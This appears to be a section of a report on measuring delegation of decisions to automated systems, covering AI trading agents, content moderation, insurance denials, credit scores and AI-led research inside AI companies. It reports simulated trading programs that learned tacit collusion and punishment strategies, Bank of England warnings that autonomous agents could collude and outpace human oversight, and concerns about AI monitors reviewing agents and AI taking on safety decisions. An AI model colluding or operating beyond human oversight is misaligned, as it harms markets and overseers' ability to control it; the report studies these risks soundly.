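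"Even in principle" is a strong claim. As Hall points out, people can predict one another without understanding the brain, by knowing how a person tends to react. Firms could learn to predict a model in the same way, by testing it in many situations. But tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, and crises tend to be unusual. Firms seemed to recognise this problem in 2024, when, as Hall understood it, they were using neural networks to find promising signals and then building those signals into simpler, more predictable programs.

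### What the automated tag misses

CME's tag records whether a person or a machine entered an order, so an order-splitting program from 2010, a neural network and a language-model agent all get the same label. If learned models replaced every hand-written rule behind the 70% automated share of US futures trading, the share would still be 70%.

Suppose investors trade €100 million of shares a day. Over five years, learned models replace many older execution algorithms, and algorithms take over some investment choices from portfolio managers.

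| Share of value traded | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, by CME's definition | 70% | 70% |
| An algorithm executes the trade (EU field 59) | 70% | 70% |
| An algorithm chooses the investment (EU field 57) | 10% | 25% |
| A learned model executes the trade | 0% | 40% |

The EU's field for investment decisions would record part of the change, in trades where firms must fill it in. But the field identifies an algorithm only by a code. If a firm replaced a written rule with a neural network, the trade report would show a new code but not that the method had changed.

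No public figure exists for the last row. To calculate one, a regulator would need a register that describes the software behind each code, including whether it follows written rules, whether it keeps learning while it trades, and whose base model it uses. The regulator could then match the register to the transaction reports and weight each kind of software by the value it traded. A yes-or-no entry for "learned" would not be enough, because quantitative funds have fitted simple statistical models to past prices for decades.

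The register should also state what each agent is allowed to do. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system initiated a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. An agent that may only choose when to sell could then be counted separately from one that may choose what to sell.

### What the surveys show

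Without such a register, the evidence on adoption comes from surveys of firms. According to Business Quarter, a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026 found that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within defined restrictions at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2%.

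These figures cover financial firms generally, so an agent that answers an insurer's customers can count as much as one that manages a portfolio. They also count firms rather than decisions, so a bank that gives one minor agent broad autonomy would count the same as a fund that lets agents run all its trading.

An earlier survey by the same two institutions, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75% of firms used some kind of AI, up from 58% in 2022. It also found that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decision-making. The 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms, so the matching numbers don't show that autonomy stayed the same between 2024 and 2026.

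International figures have similar problems. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a finding by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that 52% of finance firms use agentic AI. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary of a global survey by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that over half of firms are experimenting with agents and about 21% are past the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks the 21% are mostly financial technology companies that use agents for well-defined, repeatable tasks. Most of the firms counted as "using" agents in a headline figure may therefore only be running trials.

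Evidence specific to trading is thinner, and its quality depends on the stage of the decision:

| Stage | What is known about AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research | The main use of autonomous AI at trading firms, by the Bank of England's account |
| Execution | Software does most of it, but no official figure separates learned models from written rules |
| Investment choice | No official figure for how much money AI agents invest without a person's approval |

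The first row relies on *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. The speech cites a review by practitioners as evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. That is reassuring about who places the trades, but research can still shape an investment choice. If an agent reads the company reports and writes the only summary a manager sees, the manager may have little basis for disagreeing with it.

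### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank has become more concerned since late 2025, although it has consistently described current use as limited. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. He named herding, in which many traders make the same move, and closer links between markets, such as the UK government bond market, as possible future risks.

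The committee later criticised the Bank for waiting to see what happened. The Bank disagreed and replied that it was already running simulations, according to *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026). The FPC said in April of that year that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could rise rapidly.

In June, Breeden told a European Central Bank conference that it would probably be unrealistic to depend on a person to oversee everything an agent does. The speech gives no calculation, but if an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking them all takes over 33 hours, more than four people's full working days. People who checked faster would soon be approving actions without properly examining them. People could still set an agent's goals and limits, examine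 a sample of its actions and stop it. Breeden calls for more sophisticated ways of governing agents and holding firms accountable.

Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide controls, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Circuit breakers already stop everyone's trading. Stopping only AI agents would be less disruptive, but an exchange can't tell from the automated tag which orders come from them. It would have to stop all automated orders, including those of the market makers, or ask every firm which of its orders came from AI agents while prices were falling. Stopping only the agents could still make a fall worse if they had become important buyers.

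Breeden also suggested building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. That would address the cause more directly, but a firm whose agent gave up profit to steady the market would lose money to firms whose agents did not. Requiring all firms to include these goals could remove this disadvantage, if regulators could verify compliance.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) mostly covers other risks from AI, especially cyberattacks and the rapidly growing debt that pays for AI infrastructure, and its summary does not mention trading agents. It warns that investors following the same trend could worsen a fall in AI companies' shares, which can happen whether the investors are humans or automated systems.

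By November, the Bank was giving agents more attention in its warnings. Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the FPC's November assessment considered how many agents at different institutions might respond to similar information. Business Quarter reports that the committee concluded agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to react, even if every agent worked as intended. But the committee judged the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, and wanted safeguards to increase with the agents' authority.

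This is close to the gradual disempowerment argument, which also does not require any system to malfunction. But the Bank is concerned with financial stability, and an orderly market in which agents made every investment choice could satisfy the Bank and still leave people with little say over where money goes.

### Learning to collude

Hall's warning about collusion has some experimental support. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which learning programs took the place of traders who know what an asset is worth. Other traders traded at random or responded only to the price, and a market maker set the price after seeing the total orders.

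Trading programs would gain from colluding because each one's purchases raise the price the others pay. In an invented example, two programs know that a share priced at £100 is worth £110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price for both by £1.

| What the two programs do | Shares each buys | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3,333 | £106.67 | £11,111 |
| Hold back together | 2,500 | £105.00 | £12,500 |
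| One cheats, the other holds back | 3,750 and 2,500 | £106.25 | £14,063 and £9,375 |

Both earn more by holding back, but each is tempted to cheat. Human cartels deal with this by agreeing on limits and punishing members who exceed them. The programs in the simulation could not communicate. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each order size is in each situation. After every round, it updates the estimate for the order it placed:

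New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives future profits. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, though less often over time.

The programs learned to earn more than competing traders would. Dou, Goldstein and Ji measured how far they had moved from competition towards a perfect cartel:

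Degree of collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the example above, a profit of £12,000 each would give 0.64.

One of the two mechanisms the economists identified was a form of punishment, which the programs learned when there was little random trading. When the previous price showed that a trader had bought too much, the programs traded aggressively for a while before holding back again. In the example, cheating gains £1,563 once, but each round of open competition afterwards costs £1,389, so two rounds outweigh the gain.

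With more random trading, the price no longer shows which program cheated, but the programs could still earn high profits because of a flaw in how they learn. Large orders lose more when random trades move the price the wrong way. After a few such losses, a program gives large orders a low rating and stops placing them, so it gets no new results to correct the rating. Good luck does not cause the same lasting error, because the program keeps placing the orders it rates highly and later results bring the rating back down. Programs that share this bias all place smaller orders, which has the same effect as a cartel.

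In both cases, prices reflected less of what the informed traders knew. Regulators enforcing competition law usually look for an agreement between firms, and these programs made none. The automated share of trading would not help them detect collusion, because it is the same whether the programs compete or collude. Unusually high profits that persist would be a better sign.

The simulation shows that such collusion is possible, but not that it is common. All the programs used the same simple learning method and had a very large number of rounds to learn in a market whose structure didn't change. In real markets, firms use different methods, conditions change, and a new competitor could profit by trading more aggressively.

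### Herding among language models

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested language models in a classic laboratory experiment on herding. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees how others have traded, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader herds by following the others against its own hint. The models relied on their own hints more than human traders had, so they herded less. However, explicit instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd when that was the best strategy.

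This result is encouraging about copying, but the Bank also worries about agents that react alike to the same information, as agents built on the same base model might. The experiment doesn't test this because it gives each trader a separate hint.

An agent's prompt may influence its trading as much as the underlying model does. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) found that language models in a simulated stock market kept to the strategies in their prompts, such as looking for undervalued shares or following price trends. Agents that share a model could therefore still trade differently if given different prompts, while similar prompts could make agents from different companies trade alike.

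The Bank of England is studying herding with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. Breeden said the work aims to find out which aspects of an agent's design cause herding. In the Bank's Project Logos, AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Researchers could give all the agents the same news and vary only the base model in one set of runs and only the prompt in another. Comparing how much each change affected herding would indicate whether regulators most need to know which models firms use or to see their prompts.

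## Content moderation, insurance claims and credit scores

Few organisations outside finance record whether a person or a program made each decision. In the EU, online platforms have to do so under the Digital Services Act (DSA). A platform that removes a post, delists a product or suspends an account must send the user a "statement of reasons" and submit a copy, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Anyone can use this database to calculate the share of content moderation decisions delegated to automated systems.

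### Two labels on each statement

The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists two mandatory fields about automation in each statement. "Automated detection" records, as yes or no, whether the platform found the content by automated means. "Automated decision" records whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. CME's order tag, by comparison, has one field for how an order reached the exchange. The table applies the two DSA fields to invented cases.

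| What happened | Automated detection | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A user reports a video and a moderator removes it | No | Not automated |
| Software flags a video and a moderator watches and removes it | Yes | Not automated, or partially |
| Software finds a video and removes it | Yes | Fully automated |
| A moderator rejects one image and software removes 10,000 copies | Yes, for the copies | Partially or fully automated |

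The schema does not define "partially automated", so a platform could defend either label in the second and fourth cases. In the fourth case, a person made one judgment and software applied it 10,000 times, much as an execution algorithm turns one trading decision into many orders.

The database covers only restrictions. If software scans a million posts and removes 100, the platform files 100 statements and none for the 999,900 posts it left up. The automated share is therefore a share of removals and other restrictions, which are a small part of all the decisions a moderation system makes.

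The database also omits the content itself, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which applied ten questions about record-keeping to the format, found no field that would let an outsider re-derive a decision. Nobody can therefore check from the database alone whether a removal was right or correctly labelled. The Commission withdraws the detailed daily files after 18 months and keeps only aggregated statistics for five years, so researchers who want the detailed files for longer have to save their own copies.

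### What the platforms report

The home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* reports 3.8 billion statements about moderation decisions from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. It classes 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

The Commission's 43% mostly reflects decisions by online marketplaces. Maynard, in *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, re-aggregated the data by platform and found that a few marketplaces dominate the volume. Google Shopping alone files the large majority of statements, and Maynard describes nearly all of these as concerning product listings outside the marketplace's scope. The 43% is an unweighted count, so delisting a phone case counts as much as suspending an account that someone relies on for a living. One company could also change the figure substantially by handling product listings differently.

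Figures for social media are more informative about speech. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports. The table covers five platforms, which filed 91% of the statements.

| Platform | Statements, millions | Fully automated, in the database | Automation in the platform's own reports |
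|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 | None | Extensive |
| TikTok | 169.3 | 91% | Similar to the database |
| Pinterest | 169.1 | At most 1% (99% partially automated) | Very high |
| Instagram | 53.2 | None | Extensive |
| X | 0.2 | Almost none | Some, in earlier reports |

The fully automated share across these five platforms is about 27%. If Pinterest relabelled its partially automated decisions as fully automated, the share would rise to 56% without any change in how the platforms moderate content. In its own report, Pinterest describes most of the same work as solely automated, and the two descriptions can't both be right under one definition. Pinterest could have a good reason for the "partially automated" label, such as software that applies a moderator's decision to copies of the same content.

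X's entries are the least credible. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as not automated, yet dated nearly all of them to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. It also filed statements only about illegal content, so the database omits another 20.9 million restrictions that, according to X's own report, it imposed on its own initiative for violations of its terms.

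Other platforms' totals also disagree. The table compares restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

| Platform | In the database, millions | In its own report, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 30.0 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |

Trujillo and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from these data which total is correct or why the two differ. Platforms may count actions differently, or separate teams may prepare the two kinds of report. Either way, someone who calculated YouTube's automated share from the database would miss most of the removals YouTube says it made.

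These problems have persisted since the database opened. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reported the same contradiction at X, Facebook and Instagram, and *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found TikTok records with moderation dates earlier than the content's publication dates. From July 2025, the Commission standardised the columns in the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues still found inconsistencies at all eight platforms and called for explicit definitions of full, partial and no automation.

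*Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, concluded that they enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. This is probably right, since no workforce could read everything people post. The data are much weaker evidence for an exact percentage or for a change of a few points from one year to the next.

Platforms must also report how well their software performs, and the choice of measure matters here too. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% but a recall of 52%, where recall is the fraction of rule-breaking items that the software catches. If 100 of a million posts break the rules, and the software removes 52 of them and nothing else, it is right about 99.995% of the posts but misses nearly half of the violations. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so wide that the two figures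 may not measure the same thing.

### How Cigna's doctors denied claims

Outsiders can't see how much thought went into a moderation decision that a platform labels "partially automated". For one American health insurer, Cigna, internal records made this visible. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum published an investigation in March 2023 of PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to their account, it works as follows:

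1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one acceptable.
2. Software compares each incoming claim with the list and can approve a match automatically.
3. If the diagnosis does not match, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for Cigna.
4. The medical director signs the denials in batches.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds and that "we literally click and submit".

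Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told the reporters that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, that its doctors did not reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". The company also argues in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

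The software also made it affordable for Cigna to refuse claims that nobody had previously examined. A normal review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it less expensive to pay cheap claims without looking. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A measure of delegation that counted each signature as a human decision would have shown more human decisions after the change than before.

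### What the time per decision shows

The time a doctor spends reviewing a claim is better evidence than a signature of whether anyone exercised judgment. The signature looks the same after 1.2 seconds as after 20 minutes, but some tasks take a minimum amount of time. Most people can read about five words in 1.2 seconds, which is not enough to compare a diagnosis with a coverage policy, let alone consider a patient's history.

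An average review time of 1.2 seconds can mislead, because different ways of reviewing claims can produce it. A doctor who studied one claim in every hundred for two minutes and approved the rest unread would have the same average as a doctor who clicked through every claim in about a second. The first doctor's spot checks might catch a faulty rule, even though 99 patients in 100 got no individual review. The full distribution of review times would distinguish the two cases.

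Long review times are weaker evidence than short ones, because a reviewer can leave a screen open during lunch, and a company that knew regulators were tracking review times could disable the "approve" button for 30 seconds. Comparing times with the override rate helps. The figures ProPublica obtained were for denials, so they don't show how often a doctor refused to sign. A seeded-error test, which plants known mistakes among the machine's proposals, would be more direct.

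### Why appeals can mislead

Appeals provide a second opinion, sometimes from outside the company. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

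Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Across a much wider group of more than 49 million denials in 2021, people appealed about 0.2%, according to federal data cited by PBS. Most people may have accepted the denial as correct, or they may have found appealing too much trouble for a few hundred dollars. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company knew many patients would simply pay.

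When few people appeal, the results leave the error rate almost completely open. Let *a* be the fraction of denials that people appeal and *r* the fraction of those appeals that succeed. If every appeal reaches the right answer, then:

*a* × *r* ≤ fraction of denials that were wrong ≤ 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

If people appeal 5% of 100,000 denials and 80% of the appeals succeed, 4,000 denials were wrong and 1,000 were right. Nobody has checked the other 95,000, so the error rate could be anywhere from 4%, if all of those were correct, to 99%, if none were. At an appeal rate of 0.2% and the same success rate, the range is 0.16% to 99.96%.

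Both sides can exploit this. An insurer could truthfully report that at least 99.8% of its denials stood, and a critic could reply that 80% of those appealed were wrong. ProPublica reported on a congressional letter to Cigna that cited a success rate of about 80% for appeals against certain denials of prior authorisation (permission before treatment). The letter suggested that a similar rate for PxDx would mean patients were paying for care that their insurance should cover. But prior authorisation is a different process, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not.

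Some reversals on appeal reflect new evidence rather than a bad original decision. Cigna says its doctors would overturn a denial if an appeal showed the service was necessary. To estimate the error rate, a regulator could have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, whether or not the patients appealed. If they reviewed 400 and found 10% wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%.

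### Lawsuits and new state laws

Several patients sued Cigna in California. Many of its policies said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system. A federal judge rejected that reading in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

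The judge ruled clearly that a signature can be too little, but did so at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. A denial can be correct even if the doctor failed to decide it, and the judge also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.

One plaintiff's case shows the limits of disclosure. The judge ruled some of his claims too late because his 2016 denial letter had mentioned PxDx. He said he had understood what the system did only after reading ProPublica's article in 2023.

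The case is far from a verdict. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August left two named plaintiffs. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides proposed a timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) under which they would still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the suit can cover other patients. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

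State legislators moved faster. California passed the first law on the subject in September 2024, and five more states followed within months, according to Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials*. Becker's' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more. The laws differ in what they ask of the human reviewer:

- Nebraska does not allow AI to be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary, as the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) explains. An insurer could argue that a process like PxDx already passes, because a doctor signs.
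- Arizona has required since July 2026 that a medical director exercise "independent medical judgement" and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation (Arizona State Law Journal's *Can AI Replace Doctors* (2026)). That is a better description of the goal, but a regulator would need evidence such as review times to enforce it.
- Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter how many adverse decisions they made, for what type of service, and whether they used AI or another software tool. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase in denials.
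- Washington requires annual reports on denials that AI helped to make, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*.

If Maryland and Washington publish their reports, they could become the first regular public counts of automation in insurance denials. But Maryland's category of "another software tool" is very broad. Nearly every insurer uses software somewhere in a claim, so the state's count could approach 100% of denials and stay there whether the doctors' role shrank or grew. A count of denials that software proposed and a doctor signed within ten seconds would be narrower and more useful.

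### When a credit score is the decision

At Cigna, the software and the doctor who signed belonged to the same company. In lending, one company often produces a score and another grants or refuses the loan, so it can be unclear which of them made the decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Credit agencies could argue that the article did not cover them because they supplied a number rather than a decision, and lenders could argue that it did not cover them because a human made the decision.

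The EU Court of Justice considered this argument in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, an estimate of how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but treated the weights as a trade secret.

On 7 December 2023, the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly, so that the term can include calculating a probability. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan, so the score had a significant effect on the applicant.

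The court was also concerned about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, because the agency had made no decision. The bank would have to explain the refusal, but it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The applicant could then learn nothing about the calculation that had determined the outcome, even if the bank and the agency both followed the rules.

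The SCHUFA ruling classifies a decision by what determined the outcome rather than by who approved it last. EU trade reports do nearly the opposite, since a firm can name as the decision-maker a manager who approves every proposal a model makes. Under the SCHUFA approach, that approval would not make the decisions human.

"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's usual cutoff and the bank refuses 980 of them. The bank departs from the score only 2% of the time, which suggests strong reliance. But it might have made the same decisions without the score, since missed payments lower a score and would also worry a loan officer. Applicants with a low score and a high, stable income provide a better test. If the bank refuses them as often as everyone else with that score, its staff are probably adding little to the decision.

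The same credit score can be an automated decision at one bank and advice at another. A credit agency can count its scores but may not know how each lender uses them, so measuring the share of lending decisions delegated to automated systems would require data from the lenders. For each application, lenders would have to record the score, the other evidence and the outcome.

### The law in late 2026

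In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR still bans companies from making significant decisions solely by automated means unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the rule by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

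The Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh that claim against her rights.

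In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR so that companies could rely on the exception for contracts even when a person could have made the same decision. This would make automated lending legally safer by weakening the argument that automation isn't necessary if a loan officer could decide. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree to the change, which does not appear to have taken effect as of December 2026.

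Britain has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions as long as the company provides safeguards. The relevant provisions took effect in February 2026.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A ban with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, except for sensitive data such as health records |
| Meaning of "solely automated" | No definition in the law; guidelines look for meaningful oversight | No meaningful human involvement in the decision |
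| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment and the right to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |
| A score from another company | A decision if the lender draws strongly on it | The SCHUFA ruling does not bind UK courts, though they may consider it |

The British test allows more automation but addresses rubber-stamping more explicitly. When a company judges whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful, it must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A British insurer that spent 1.2 seconds on each medical claim it denied would have trouble showing meaningful involvement. Because the claims contain health data, it would also face the stricter rules Britain kept for sensitive information.

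These definitions apply well beyond lending. *When Is a Decision Automated* notes that public authorities use automated systems to allocate benefits, detect tax fraud and identify asylum seekers without valid documents, and asks whether the legal categories reflect such different uses. The British act lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could use that power to make organisations record review times and override rates, which neither EU nor British law currently requires.

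## Research decisions inside AI companies

AI companies now delegate much of the work of building new AI systems to existing ones. Current laws mostly don't require them to report how much, but several publish figures voluntarily. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude, the company's family of AI models, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. By comparison, the automated share of US futures trading rose by about five percentage points between 2014–16 and 2016–18. Only the 2019 jump in the European bond figures was faster than the rise in Claude's share, and a change in classification could explain it.

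### Work, review, direction and authorisation

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research distinguish four parts of AI research that a company can hand to AI agents. Apollo tests AI models and the software that monitors them.

| Part | What it covers | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Writing research code, preparing training data, scoring a model's answers during training | Mostly AI agents |
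| Review | Checking agents' plans and results, and watching for harmful behaviour | Mostly AI monitors, with people reading a small selection |
| Direction | Deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run | People set the broad direction, and agents design some experiments |
| Authorisation | Approving steps that would be severe or hard to reverse if wrong, such as releasing a model | People |

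These parts closely match the stages in Fama and Jensen's account of how companies separate management from oversight. If delegation stays safe because of that separation, letting agents write the code matters much less than letting them review and authorise it.

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues warn that companies are increasingly handing high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and releases, to AI. They infer this from the rise to 26%. But Anthropic counts a task as AI-led when an agent does most of it from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve the result, so the figure is weak evidence of who approves releases. Later in the report, Pistillo and colleagues state that people still make such decisions.

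### Six levels of automation

The 26% comes from a six-level scale that the research group Epoch AI proposed in June 2026. Anthropic's published shares imply roughly this distribution for August:

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Under 10% for levels 0 to 2 together |
| 1 and 2 | Gives more limited help than at level 3 | |
| 3, "AI collaborates" | Does large pieces under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces | Over 64% |
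| 4, "AI leads" | Does most of a task from a broad request, while people supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
| 5 | Works with full autonomy | None of the work measured |

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The line between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely a person directed the agent, which is often a matter of opinion. If a different rater moved a tenth of the level 3 work to level 4, the AI-led share would rise from 26% to about 32%. A rater that relied on written records could also miss that an engineer had planned the whole project at a whiteboard before typing a single broad request. Such errors are unlikely to explain the entire rise from under 1%, unless the rating method or the way staff recorded their work changed.

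An average can also hide research that runs almost without people. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, with people still doing or closely directing most of each line, or it might lead every task in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level for each type of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

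### Why the companies' figures don't match

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By November, the share was over 90%. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, which developers then review. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute in October.

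The 90% figure for Anthropic is the share of code written by AI, while the 88% figure for Google DeepMind is the share of code changes that needed a person. Both figures could describe the same company. For example, AI could write every line of 100 code changes while engineers steer 88 of them. Counting changes also gives a one-line correction the same weight as a new program.

Claude's share of the code doesn't show whether people write less than before, either. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, people wrote 1.6 times as much as they used to. They wrote less only if Claude's share was above 87.5%. This calculation is rough because it combines a figure for the typical engineer with one for the whole company. Some of Claude's code was for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In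 April, it made more than 800 fixes that the engineer overseeing it thought would have taken a person four years.

Two other figures are similar but differ in scope. OpenAI reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organisation. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked across the whole company, including sales and legal. Pistillo and colleagues also quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. At that rate, six agent hours that included waiting would contain only 1.2 hours of work.

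METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data and interviews to assess how fast research is advancing, which none of the figures above measure. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. It accepts no payment from their developers, but they give it free use of the models. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason.

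In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. In November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building later AI models a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if progress would have slowed without that help.

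Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

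### Can agents choose what to research?

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak model's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

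The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A clear score makes it much easier to choose the next experiment, because an agent can try many ideas and keep whatever raises the score. Most research has no such score. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in an ordinary week. Their result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

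A second test, closer to everyday judgment, used 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour during a session with Claude. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked each to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposal from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the one from the best model of April 2026 in 64%.

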